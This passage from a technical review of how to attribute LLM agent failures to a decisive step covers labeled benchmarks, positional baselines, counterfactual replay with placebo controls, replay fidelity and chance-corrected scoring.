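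It is hard to say which step of that run was the decisive error. The transfer is a reasonable answer, but the agent could also have changed the reservation one step earlier. Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up, which is either the transfer to a human or the last time it used a tool. They acknowledge that this is a convention.

To find harmful actions, they replayed simulated customer-service runs from τ-bench. They first made the correct changes to a fresh copy of the database, which gave them the target state. Then they replayed longer and longer portions of each failed run and checked whether the correct changes could still produce that state. The step after which they no longer could is the confirmed decisive step. This is how they found the 66 cases among the 596 failures of their main collection (11.1%). The share varied enormously between tasks and agents:

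| Tasks | Agent | Failed runs | Runs with a confirmed decisive step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Mistral-24B | 30 | 0.0 |
| τ-bench, retail | Llama-3.1-8B | 442 | 2.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | CoderForge-32B | 198 | 7.6 |
| τ-bench, airline | Llama-3.1-8B | 154 | 36.4 |
| τ²-bench, retail | GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63.3 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87.4 |

The two Llama-3.1-8B rows make up the main collection. On airline tasks, the share was over a third with Llama-3.1-8B and zero with Mistral-24B, so it depends on how an agent tends to fail as well as on the task.

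The coding figure is the least certain. A run counts as unrecoverable if the software tests still fail after the reference repair. If a run instead counts as unrecoverable when the repair can no longer be applied to the changed files, the figure rises from 7.6% to 52.4%. The paper also reports that the stricter criterion located a decisive step in 120 of the 198 runs, which is inconsistent with the 7.6%.

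The other 89% of failures in the main collection may still have had a decisive error, because the procedure looks for a point of no return. By the usual definition, an early transfer to a human can be a decisive error, because replacing it with the right reservation change would have saved the run. But a correct action at any of several other steps might have saved it too, so a judge that names one of those steps is not clearly wrong.

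Annotators could also agree on a step that did not cause the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that someone reading a finished transcript cannot tell a cause from something that merely accompanies the failure. Shen and colleagues found some support for this when they compared labels with the agent's measured chance of success, though they had only one human annotator and 30 failed runs. The annotator and Claude Opus 5.5 both placed most labels where that chance had already fallen or did not change. Canale and Soulis avoid such labels by scoring a judge on whether its proposed correction makes the run succeed when they replay it.

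### The case for a single label

In several datasets, annotators agree quite well. In Traverse, for example, the kappa for the step is 0.73. Chen and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent in TraceElephant, before the annotators discussed their differences. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), two people labeled each of 1,184 failed coding runs, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94 on the main labels. In *TRAJDEBUG*, agreement among three annotators on the critical step was 0.91 for customer-service runs and 0.674 for longer runs with more code.

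Some of these figures are probably too high. The two annotators for *Failure as a Process* started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have led them to the same answer. *TRAJDEBUG* computed the 0.674 only on the 86 runs where at least two of the three annotators had agreed. Dropping disputed cases, as ProcessBench did with about 30% of its solutions, makes the remaining labels more reliable but the benchmark less like the failures a developer will meet.

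Experiments that change individual steps also suggest that blame is often concentrated. *CausalFlow* (2026) reports that in a large share of failed runs, only one to three steps received its highest score for causing the wrong outcome. This supports looking for a few decisive steps, but a label that names only one step can't cover three candidates.

Imperfect labels can also be good enough to compare methods. *LongRCA Bench* took the runs that several people had labeled and repeatedly drew from those people's answers. Its own method came first in all 10,000 draws. But that method already had a large lead, scoring 24.1% on the full benchmark against 13.2% for the next best, so the result doesn't show that the labels can rank methods only a few points apart.

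Single labels are therefore useful as long as nobody treats every mismatch as the judge's mistake. A judge could reason well and still score far below 100%, especially on long runs.

### What a judge can score without reading

Decisive steps are not spread evenly over a run, so a rule that always names the same position can score well. Naagarajan and Streif propose subtracting the best such rule from a judge's accuracy. They call the difference the *positional lift*:

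L = accuracy of the judge − accuracy of the best positional rule.

They consider three rules: always name the first, middle or last step. To avoid favoring a rule that did well by luck, they also pick the best rule on a random half of the runs and test it on the other half, repeating this for many random splits.

Here is the calculation for two sets of runs, using the rules' accuracy on the full sets:

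| Runs | Best rule | Method | Positional lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 failed τ-bench retail runs | Last step, 96% | Detector based on the agent's internal activations, 12% | 12 − 96 = −84 points |
| 126 short Who&When logs | First step, 16% | GPT-4o judge, 30% | 30 − 16 = +14 points |

The retail runs average fewer than five steps, and nearly all the failures are omissions, so the label is nearly always at the end. A 96% score there would not show whether a judge understood the run. When Naagarajan and Streif kept only the 38 failed runs with a confirmed decisive step, the best positional rule scored 44%, about the same as random guessing (43%).

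A judge that did read the run can also have a negative lift if it looks for a different step from the one the labels mark. GPT-4o tended to look for an early cause, while the labels marked the point where the agent gave up. Naagarajan and Streif tested the effect of this mismatch on another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, using airline runs. Telling it that the label for an omission is the point where the agent gives up raised its accuracy from 41% to 85% on one set of runs and from 5% to 31% on another. A large part of its apparent weakness therefore came from not being told which step the labels mark, though it still scored below the rule of naming the last step, which got 88% and 67%.

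GPT-4o's 14-point lift on Who&When depends on comparing it with those three rules. Always naming the second step scores 26%, which reduces the lift to 4 points. Naagarajan and Streif also say that the 14-point lift is not clearly different from zero. This is surprising because they report a smaller lift of 9.5 points on the same logs, with an interval of 1 to 18, which excludes zero.

Several published systems do much better. RAFFLES, AgenTracer, CORRECT and CHIEF were all designed for failure attribution. Naagarajan and Streif compared their reported scores with the best of the three rules, allowing for uncertainty in both:

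| System | Part of Who&When | Exact step (%) | Lift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Short | 51.6 | +35.7 | +25 to +46 |
| AgenTracer-8B, with the correct answer | Short | 42.9 | +27.0 | +16 to +37 |
| CORRECT | Short | 38.1 | +22.2 | +12 to +33 |
| AgenTracer-8B, without it | Short | 37.3 | +21.4 | +11 to +32 |
| Best original prompt | Short | 25.4 | +9.5 | −1 to +19 |
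| CHIEF | Long | 29.3 | +17.2 | +2 to +31 |
| RAFFLES | Long | 27.6 | +15.5 | +2 to +29 |
| AgenTracer-8B | Long | 20.7 | +8.6 | −5 to +21 |
| CORRECT | Long | 17.2 | +5.1 | −7 to +17 |
| Best original prompt | Long | 8.6 | −3.4 | −14 to +7 |

Six of the ten results are clearly better than the positional rules. Four of those six are on the short part, and each beats the second-step rule by at least 11 points. The best original prompt, from the paper that introduced Who&When, does not beat that rule.

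The frontier models that Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested in 2026 also comfortably beat the best fixed-position rule. That rule scores 26.0% on the short part and 13.4% on the long part, where it always picks the ninth step. On each part, the best model scored about 26 points higher, though the models were tested on only about half the logs.

Position matters less in written mathematics. On ProcessBench, the best of the three rules does only about 1.1 times as well as random guessing, compared with 1.9 to 3.3 times on benchmarks of agent runs. Naagarajan and Streif tested 30 combinations of a method and a dataset themselves, and six remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, all of them judges on ProcessBench. For example, Qwen2.5-7B found the first error in 52% of faulty GSM8K solutions, while the best rule found it in 19%.

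Agent accuracy should also be compared with a simple baseline. On *LongRCA Bench*, always naming the role that fails most often in each of the five sources gives 40.3% accuracy. The team's own method reaches 51.1%, but the other five methods score between 19.0% and 27.5%, so a developer would be right more often with the baseline guess than with any of those five.

### When the text gives the error away

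Injecting errors avoids much of the uncertainty about labels. *Who&When Pro* injects each error at a known point and, according to *ReCast*, keeps only those that turned a success into a failure. But an injected error can leave traces that a judge could learn to recognize without understanding what went wrong.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) proposes four tests of whether the labels and scores can be trusted. *Input restriction* checks whether a simple program can predict the label from a small part of the record. *Cue following* moves a telltale sign to see whether the judge's answer changes. *Residual accuracy* measures the judge's accuracy on the runs that the simple program gets wrong. *Aggregation* checks whether a ranking depends on the mix of failures or the scoring method.

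For input restriction, they trained a word classifier that scores each step only on its own words and picks the highest-scoring one. It cannot compare a step with earlier steps or with the task. They applied it to the two agent systems in *Who&When Pro* whose text runs record the agent's reasoning at each step. Given only the reasoning, it found the error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, which acts in a simulated house, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of smolagents. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, was right in 58.8% of the ALFAgent runs.

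A careful reader might spot some of these errors from the step alone. In one run, the agent has to put a cellphone in a desk and argues that a CD is much the same kind of object. Other errors look artificial. In 46 runs, the reasoning at the wrong step begins with the words "Repetitive loop". In another seven, the supposed loop is at the first step, where there is nothing to repeat. GPT-4.1 found only 15% of these looping errors, compared with 68% of the others, so it was not relying on the obvious phrase. Deleting this and other recurring phrases lowered the classifier's accuracy only to 98.4%. Xu and Gao could not tell whether the classifier was recognizing the mistakes themselves or traces of how they were injected.

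ALFAgent's injected errors can also be located without examining the mistake itself. The steps after the injected error contain no recorded reasoning, so choosing the last step that has any gives the correct answer in 310 of the 311 runs.

To test whether judges use this cue, Xu and Gao filled the empty fields after the error with plausible reasoning about the task, leaving the error where it was. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 9.0 points for Claude Sonnet 5. Neither model changed any of its correct answers to the new last step with reasoning.

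Models trained on the labels behaved very differently. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models, twice each, and tested them on tasks they had not seen in training:

| Judge | Original runs (%) | With reasoning added after the error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before training | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 100.0 and 99.7 | 2.3 and 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 51.4 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 99.7 and 99.7 | 64.0 and 68.8 |

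The trained models lost between 31 and 99 points. Confusion from the added text probably doesn't explain such large losses, since Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points before training. The models had learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped. At most 8.4% of their answers moved to the new last step, so checking only for that movement would have missed the problem.

These results come from a single agent system and small models, but they are reason for caution about any judge trained on injected errors. That includes *ReCast*'s detector, which did very well on *Who&When Pro* after training on other runs from it. No task had runs in both the training and the test data, so the detector could not do well by memorizing tasks, but it could still have learned signs that many injected errors share.

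In *Who&When Pro*, the decisive wrong step can also often be guessed from its position, though not for ALFAgent. For each agent system, Xu and Gao chose either the last or the second-to-last step and always named that one. This rule was right in 51.4% of all 6,257 text runs, more often than any judge that read whole runs at once in the *ReCast* tests. The best step-by-step judge in those tests scored 63.6%, only about 12 points higher than the rule.

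On the benchmark's video runs, always guessing the last step scored 63.3% on average, slightly ahead of GPT-4.1's 59.8%. For one of the two video systems, GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 errors that this guess missed, a residual accuracy of 60%, but it also missed 39 errors that the guess found. Residual accuracy can therefore make a judge look better than it is unless the report also gives the number of errors that only the guess found.

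The scoring rule can hide differences too. In Aegis, a benchmark where a judge has to name all the faulty agents in a conversation, blaming every agent scored an F1 of 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of the conversations, while blaming every agent was exactly right in 1.5%.

AFTraj, the collection of runs for catching errors while agents are still working, contains both injected and natural failures. Its test set has 108 of the former and 55 of the latter. Xu and Gao compared two judges, a word classifier that sees only the current turn, and a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on Qwen3-8B's internal activations:

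| Method | Natural failures (%) | Injected failures (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5 | 48.1 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5 | 63.9 | 60.7 |
| Probe | 30.9 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Word classifier | 20.0 | 65.7 | 50.3 |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 each give 82 correct answers overall, but only 36 of those are on the same runs. The classifier does much better on injected failures, and GPT-4.1 does much better on natural ones. The probe ranks first only because about two-thirds of the failures are injected. If that share fell below 63%, DeepSeek V4 Pro would overtake the probe.

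The kind of task may explain part of this contrast, because all the coding failures in the test set are injected and most of the agentic failures are natural. Among the 68 agentic failures, the classifier's advantage on injected errors shrinks from 45.7 points to 12.5 and could be due to chance. In a larger sample of 468 agentic failures, Xu and Gao compared a word classifier with one that used only features such as a turn's position and length. The word classifier was more accurate on injected failures (64.2% against 44.6%) but slightly less accurate on natural ones (58.1% against 63.1%). The wording of a single turn therefore seems to reveal injected errors in particular, so for a developer whose agents fail on their own, results on natural failures are the better basis for choosing a judge.

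## Can rerunning the agent show which step was decisive?

Counterfactual replay is a direct way to test whether a step was decisive, and it needs no human labels. A researcher restores the run to the state before a suspected step, corrects that step and lets the agent continue. If the agent now succeeds, the correction may have repaired the run, but the agent may also just have been luckier the second time.

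### Causal repair

ReplayRCA, the benchmark that Canale and Soulis released in October 2026, is designed to separate repair from luck. A judge reads a failed run, then names one step and one replacement action. It knows that the run failed, but not why. The benchmark tests the answer as follows:

1. It restores the environment by re-executing the recorded actions before the chosen step, and checks that every observation matches the original exactly.
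2. It executes the judge's action in place of the agent's own.
3. It lets the same agent continue until the agent declares the task complete or runs out of steps. It repeats this five times, because the agent's later choices vary.
4. It returns to the same state, executes the agent's original action, and again lets the agent continue five times.

The continuations with the original action are the placebo. Let Yⱼ(t, a) be 1 if continuation j succeeds after action a at step t, and 0 if it fails. If aₜ is the original action, a′ the replacement and k the number of continuations (here five), then

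causal repair = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ).

Canale and Soulis report this difference in percentage points. A judge scores zero if its correction does only as well as leaving the run alone, and below zero if it does worse.

The placebo matters because agents often recover without help. When Canale and Soulis restarted the failed runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. That is surprisingly high, since they had kept only cases where the agent failed its task in at least two of three fresh attempts. When they replayed an agent's first irreversible action, such as a refund, the agent went on to succeed only 3.5% of the time on average. The likely explanation is that a wrong refund makes the run fail whatever happens next, while a restart at an earlier step gives the agent another chance to read a document it had missed.

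At the steps that judges chose, the placebo succeeded much less often, probably because repeating the original action there usually repeated the mistake. Accounting for the placebo lowered the 13 tested models' scores by 2 to 12 points, enough to affect their ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro's corrections led to success about as often as Kimi K3's (53.2% versus 53.5%), but its causal repair score was six points lower.

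Causal repair does not measure only how harmful the original step was. The placebo estimates V(hₜ), the agent's chance of success after its original action at step t. The score therefore has two parts:

causal repair ≈ [success rate with a′ − V(hₜ₋₁)] + [V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)].

The first bracket is how much better the replacement is than the agent's usual choice at that point. The second is the drop caused by the original action, which Shen and colleagues use to define the decisive step. A judge can therefore score well through the first bracket at a step where the agent did nothing wrong, for example by making the agent open a crucial document it would normally ignore.

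### Results on ReplayRCA

The runs take place in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and write to customers. The tasks contain traps such as an outdated policy or two customers with the same name, and a program checks the final state of the system. There are 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps each.

Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, at +51.3 points (95% interval +40 to +63). GPT-6 Astra scored +42.9, Claude Fable 5.1 +36.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5, the lowest, +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is unreliable. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort, and raising it improved Haiku 5.5's score by 15.2 points.

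Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Some runs contain several independent mistakes, which a single action cannot fix. When the checker found three or more kinds of fault in a run, the average repair was +13.4, compared with +73.5 when the run was missing only a refund and a proper e-mail.

These scores are not comparable to the exact step accuracies on most long agent runs, which are lower, because ReplayRCA accepts any step at which the correction works. The failing agents were also small models, and 41 of the 62 failures came from one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Canale and Soulis searched 210 attempts by a stronger agent and found no failures persistent enough to include.

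Canale and Soulis also forced GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step of every run. Its score fell 17.1 points, from +45.2 to +28.1. Always picking the last step therefore hurts the score here, unlike on some labeled benchmarks, but Sol kept more than half its score. It still read the run and chose the action. The last step is also normally where the agent declares the task complete, so a judge can use it to issue a refund the agent forgot. When models chose the last step freely, their corrections succeeded 90% of the time.

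Knowing that the run failed can also help. In a second test, models watched the same runs live, without knowing how they would end, and could replace one irreversible action before the agent took it. GPT-6.1 Sol's repair fell from +45.2 to +30.6, while the three other models tested both ways showed no clear change. Sol tended to intervene early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later.

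### One step apart

One of the failures shows how much a single step can matter. An agent handling a complaint about late deliveries issued a refund of €2.66 at step 42, e-mailed the customer at step 43 and declared the task complete at step 44. The only fault the checker reported was that the required e-mail was missing or incomplete.

| Judge | Step | Replacement action | Successes with replacement | Successes with original | Causal repair |
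|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 and six others | 43 | Send a different e-mail | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | 43 | Send a different e-mail | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

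Gemini 3.8 Flash blamed the refund, but the refund was correct. The larger refund it suggested could not be undone, so all five continuations failed. When the agent instead repeated the original refund and wrote a new e-mail, it got the e-mail right in three of five attempts. If step 43 were labeled as the decisive error, a tolerance of one step would count Gemini's answer as correct, even though its advice ruined a run that would probably have succeeded on a second try.

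The placebos also suggest that the e-mail was the mistake. The agent succeeded in three of five continuations after the original step 42, but in only one of five after the original step 43. With so few continuations, though, a difference of two successes could easily be due to chance.

Looking up an order at step 34 also helped, even though the original agent later issued the right refunds. When rerun from step 34, the agent has to work out those refunds again, so the extra information may have prevented new mistakes as well as the recorded one.

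### Does agreement with a label predict repair?

To see how labels would have ranked the models, Canale and Soulis scored each model against a consensus label for each failure, the step that the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra matched this label on 87% of the failures, more than any other model, but came eighth in causal repair. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement with the label and causal repair was only 0.43.

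Canale and Soulis conclude that agreeing on where a run went wrong is different from being able to repair it. That is plausible, but noise explains part of the low correlation. When they split the failures at random into two halves and ranked the models by causal repair on each, the two rankings correlated only 0.47 on average. Within the benchmark, agreement was also a useful sign of where a correction would help. Corrections at the consensus step scored +48.1 on average, compared with +30.5 at other steps. The consensus came from models, so this result may not carry over to human labels.

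### What other replay studies measured

Researchers also use replay to create training labels, as in *AgenTracer* (2025), and to debug failed runs. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divided each multi-agent run at the points where the agents made a new plan. A model named a suspected mistake in each part and rewrote the plan or instruction there, and the agents continued from that point three times. The continuations succeeded 17.6% of the time on both sets of tasks from the long part of Who&When, 27.5% on easier GAIA tasks and 49.0% on GSMPlus, a set of math problems.

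DoVer has no placebo, so these figures include lucky recoveries. A later study gives some idea of how many. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, replayed 50 failed runs in each of seven settings, once with the original step and once with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Agent system | Tasks | Success with original step (%) | Success with corrected step (%) | Difference (points) |
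|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 1.0 | 47.2 | +46.2 |
| MathChat | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 1.0 | 42.0 | +41.0 |
| ChatDev | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 8.0 | 35.8 | +27.8 |
| MathChat | OlympiadBench | 28.0 | 51.0 | +23.0 |
| MathChat | GSMPlus | 42.1 | 49.4 | +7.3 |
| Magentic-One | GAIA | 2.7 | 7.6 | +4.9 |
| MrlX | Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 9.5 | 5.8 | −3.7 |

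DoVer's 49.0% success rate on GSMPlus also came from a MathChat system. In MASIF, a similar system succeeded 42.1% of the time with no correction, so luck could account for most of DoVer's best result. The two systems used different language models, so the difference between these figures doesn't measure the effect of DoVer's corrections. On GAIA, unchanged replays of Magentic-One almost never succeeded, so DoVer's success rates there are more likely to reflect real repairs.

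DoVer counts a suspected mistake as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the new instruction but make little progress. Between 29% and 67% of cases were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the instruction. In one case, the web-browsing agent was instructed to jump to the bottom of a page but could only scroll one screen at a time. Ma and colleagues added the missing function and improved the agent's handling of PDF files, and DoVer could then repair three runs that had been inconclusive. A failed repair therefore doesn't prove that the judge suspected the wrong step.

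*CausalFlow* uses a more generous test. It tries up to three replacements for a step and counts the step as causally responsible if any of them leads to success. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) in math, coding, web questions and medical browsing. It has no placebo either, and allowing several attempts makes a lucky success more likely. An agent with a 20% chance of recovering by itself would succeed in at least one of three independent attempts about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

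CausalFlow tested its 201 coding repairs by running the code, but for the other 354 it relied on a language model's prediction of whether the changed run would succeed. In a manual check of the two browsing benchmarks, about nine in ten of the repairs that could be assessed were correct. The model that wrote the repairs was also shown the correct answer and told not to use it directly. Without that answer, the success rate of its proposals fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on the harder web questions, but did not fall in math or coding. The paper's evidence that only a few steps are usually responsible is therefore weaker than if every repair had been tested by a real replay with a placebo.

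The choice of step seems to matter. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, replayed 536 failed multi-agent runs from different points. Intervening at the last step repaired 1.3% of the runs, and intervening at a random step repaired 3.7%. Intervening at a step that showed signs of trouble repaired 20.2%, while rerunning the whole task up to three times repaired 6.9%. However, the best method also told the agent what seemed to be wrong, so the gain did not come only from the choice of step.

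Even a successful rerun can leave the original mistake in place. In one of Luan and colleagues' tasks, the agents had to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over a ten-year period. They never found the weather records, but on one rerun they answered 30%, noting that they had relied on general patterns. The answer was right, so the run counted as repaired.

### When several steps can repair the run

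A successful replay shows that correcting one step can repair the run, but it doesn't rule out that correcting another step would work too. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making the agent read the policy at step 5 could repair the run, and so could correcting the amount at step 40. The earlier correction addresses the origin of the failure, but the later one may be more reliable because it leaves the agent fewer chances to make another mistake.

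Ma and colleagues found a similar problem when they reviewed 29 of the long logs in Who&When. They considered the labeled step uncertain in 14, and nine of those contained several attempts at the task, each with its own possible error. GPT-5 named the labeled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

In MASIF, correcting errors that a judge had considered not decisive still clearly raised the success rate in four of the seven settings. The judge may have been wrong about some of those errors, or the corrections may have given the agents extra help. The largest gains were on multiple-choice questions, where a strong model's correction could easily contain the answer. ReplayRCA reduces this risk by deleting or shortening free text in the replacement action, so that a judge cannot simply tell the agent what to do.

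Sometimes two mistakes cause a failure only in combination. In the chair example, the quote is wrong only if the pricing agent opens the old table and the checking agent skips its comparison. Shah divides the blame with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each mistake adds over every order in which the mistakes could be considered. With the earlier probabilities, the chances of failure are:

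- 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 if both agents choose afresh;
- 0.80 if the old table is fixed in place and the checking agent chooses afresh;
- 0.25 if the skipped check is fixed in place and the pricing agent chooses afresh;
- 1 if both mistakes are fixed in place.

The old table adds 0.60 to the chance of failure if it is counted first and 0.75 if it is counted second, for an average of 0.675. The skipped check adds 0.05 or 0.20, for an average of 0.125. The pricing agent gets 84% of the blame, compared with 75% under Shen and colleagues' method, which follows the order of the run. Shah has tested this approach only on small artificial models with known causes, and estimating the shares of blame for a real agent would require many more reruns.

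Some failures may not require a wrong action. *VERSE* (2026) removes steps from coding runs instead of replacing them. It lets the agent continue from the last remaining step, and accepts the shorter version of a failed run only if the final code fails the same tests. In 5 of 235 accepted versions, the agent made no edits, and the tests failed because the code was already broken.

### Is the restored run the same run?

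Replay works only if the earlier state can be restored. A real refund or e-mail can't simply be taken back, and websites change. In one of Luan and colleagues' runs, a Wikipedia service worked normally the first time but rejected the request during the replay. The logs published with Who&When are too incomplete to replay, so Ma and colleagues had to run the tasks again and collect new failures.

A single rerun is poor evidence about any step, because the rest of the run can change even when the earlier steps are restored. When Luan and colleagues replayed failures from the step they had identified as the problem, the same failure occurred 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.0% when they reran the whole task. Successful runs can also change. In the MASIF study, Huang and colleagues replayed Magentic-One runs that had solved their GAIA tasks, and without a correction the replays succeeded only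 36.7% of the time.

Restored environments can differ from the originals in ways that are hard to notice. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* tested this in a simulation where tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program replaced the language model, so the agent could not cause any difference. The saved states looked identical to the originals, but 9 of 24 restored runs differed from the live run when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 of 24 differed when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not stored the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tools would fail. Saving that position removed every difference.

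Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed, and the final grades never changed, so comparing the copies or checking the grades would not have revealed the problem. According to the paper, neither DoVer nor CausalFlow reports how closely its replays matched the original runs.

Causal repair compares average success rates, so a different sequence of random numbers does not necessarily bias it. The placebo and the correction also start from the same restored state, so the comparison can still be fair. But if that state is missing something important, the result describes a slightly different run from the one that failed.

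*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and compared its printed output, database changes and test results with the originals. All three matched in 42 runs under the original settings. Resetting the random-number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. Ignoring the printed output shrank the gap between the two settings from 26 runs to 4, so most of the mismatches were only in the text, such as the expiry time of a login token. A live agent would read that text, however, and might react to it.

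Two reconstructions can pass all three checks and still behave differently later. Liu and Lu had two such reconstructions of one run. In each, they ran a short program that logged out with the current login token and then tried to use an earlier one. The earlier token still worked in one reconstruction, but in the other the two tokens were identical, so logging out had disabled both. The same correction could therefore produce different results depending on which reconstruction the agent continued from.

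Longer runs were also harder to reproduce. Under the original settings, only 4 of the 24 runs with at least 20 interactions passed all three checks, compared with 38 of the 47 shorter ones. Liu and Lu did not measure how this affects repair results. But a study that keeps only the runs it can reproduce exactly could lose most of the long ones, where judges have the most trouble finding the decisive step.

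## Why is finding the step harder than judging the whole run?

Judges seem to score much higher at detecting faulty runs than at finding the wrong step. On the software tasks in Rahman and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 70 for detecting faulty runs but named the right step in only 22% of them. Comparing these raw scores is misleading, because someone guessing between two verdicts will be right far more often than someone guessing among all the steps in a run.

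### Correcting for chance

A standard correction measures how far a judge gets from guessing (0) to a perfect score (1):

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

For the location of an error in a run of n steps, chance is about 1/n. For a verdict, let R be the share of faulty runs that the judge flags and F the share of sound runs that it flags by mistake. The average of R and 1 − F is 50% for any judge that flags runs at random, however often it does so. Correcting that average for chance gives

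((R + 1 − F)/2 − 1/2) / (1/2) = R − F.

F1 has no such fixed chance level, which is why a rule that flags every run scores so well on Traverse.

The table shows both corrections, as percentages, for three of the Traverse judges. Here n is the median length of the faulty runs, so chance is about 4% for SWE-bench and TerminalBench and 11% for BixBench.

| Judge | SWE-bench, verdict | SWE-bench, step | TerminalBench, verdict | TerminalBench, step | BixBench, verdict | BixBench, step |
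|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 18 | 18 | 29 | 68 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 | 23 | 27 | 27 | 58 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 3 | 42 | 21 | 58 | 32 |

After correction, Gemini 3.1 Pro is about as good at finding the decisive wrong step as at judging the whole run, and GPT-5.5 is better at finding the step on TerminalBench. Opus 4.6 is still clearly worse at finding the step. The scoring therefore accounts for most of the apparent gap for some judges, but a real gap remains for others.

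The correction is rough, because a rule that always names the same common position could score above 1/n. Positional lift is stricter on this point because it subtracts the score of the best such rule. A corrected score also doesn't help the developer, who still gets the wrong step or no step from GPT-5.5 in 78% of the faulty software runs.

### How false alarms add up

As with the Who&When logs, a step-by-step judge has more chances to stop too early when the error comes late. The same arithmetic also covers its verdicts. Let f again be the probability that it wrongly flags a sound step, d the probability that it recognizes the real error, and k the position of that error. If these judgments are independent, the judge

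- names the error exactly with probability d(1 − f)^(k−1);
- flags the run by step k with probability 1 − (1 − d)(1 − f)^(k−1);
- flags a sound run of k steps with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k.

These are the results for f = 3% and d = 80%:

| Position of the error (k) | Names the exact step (%) | Flags the faulty run by step k (%) | Flags a sound run of k steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71 | 82 | 14 |
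| 20 | 45 | 89 | 46 |
| 60 | 13 | 97 | 84 |

If the error is at step 20 and the judge objects to step 7, the location is wrong but the verdict counts as correct. The verdict on faulty runs therefore looks better as runs get longer, while the location gets worse. The same false alarms also occur in sound runs, and this judge would flag 60% of sound runs with 30 steps. Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the corrected verdict:

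R − F = (d − f)(1 − f)^(k−1).

This is almost the same as the probability of naming the exact step, with d − f in place of d. At step 20, it is 43%, compared with 45% for naming the exact step. Once false alarms are counted against the verdict, this kind of judge is no more reliable at judging the whole run than at locating the wrong step.

A judge that rarely objects to a correct step can still produce as many false alarms as Traverse found. GPT-5.5 flagged about 55% of the sound software runs, which have a median length of 33.5 steps. A step-by-step judge that wrongly objected to 2.4% of steps would flag about as many. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents, provides more direct evidence. On the longest quarter of its runs, judges' accuracy at identifying the first error fell more than their accuracy on individual steps, as the formula predicts. Judges often rejected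 correct steps because they read too much into a rule or assumed a constraint that did not exist.

The independence assumption fails when false alarms cluster in some runs, as they may when a judge misunderstands a task and objects to many of its steps. Suppose a judge raises no false alarms in half of all runs and wrongly flags 6% of sound steps in the other half. Its average is still 3%, but it would name an error at step 60 in 41% of runs, not the 13% the formula predicts. The formula can therefore underestimate how well a judge does on long runs. It also doesn't describe a judge that reads the whole run before answering, as the Traverse judges did, because such a judge can compare suspicious steps.

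Repeated attempts by the same judge are not independent either. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter judge assessed 50 customer-service runs in which the agent's reply contained an invented promise, answering three times for each run. The majority vote missed 42 of the 50 runs, and in 32 of those 42 none of the three answers flagged the run, so more votes would not have helped much.

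### Errors that come in clusters

Even a judge that raises no false alarms can find it easier to judge the whole run than to locate the decisive wrong step, because agents often make several mistakes in a row. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, a step that followed a correct one was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% of the time in terminal work. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. If those chances stayed the same at every step, a stretch of wrong steps would last 1.7 steps on average in software engineering and 2.4 in terminal work.

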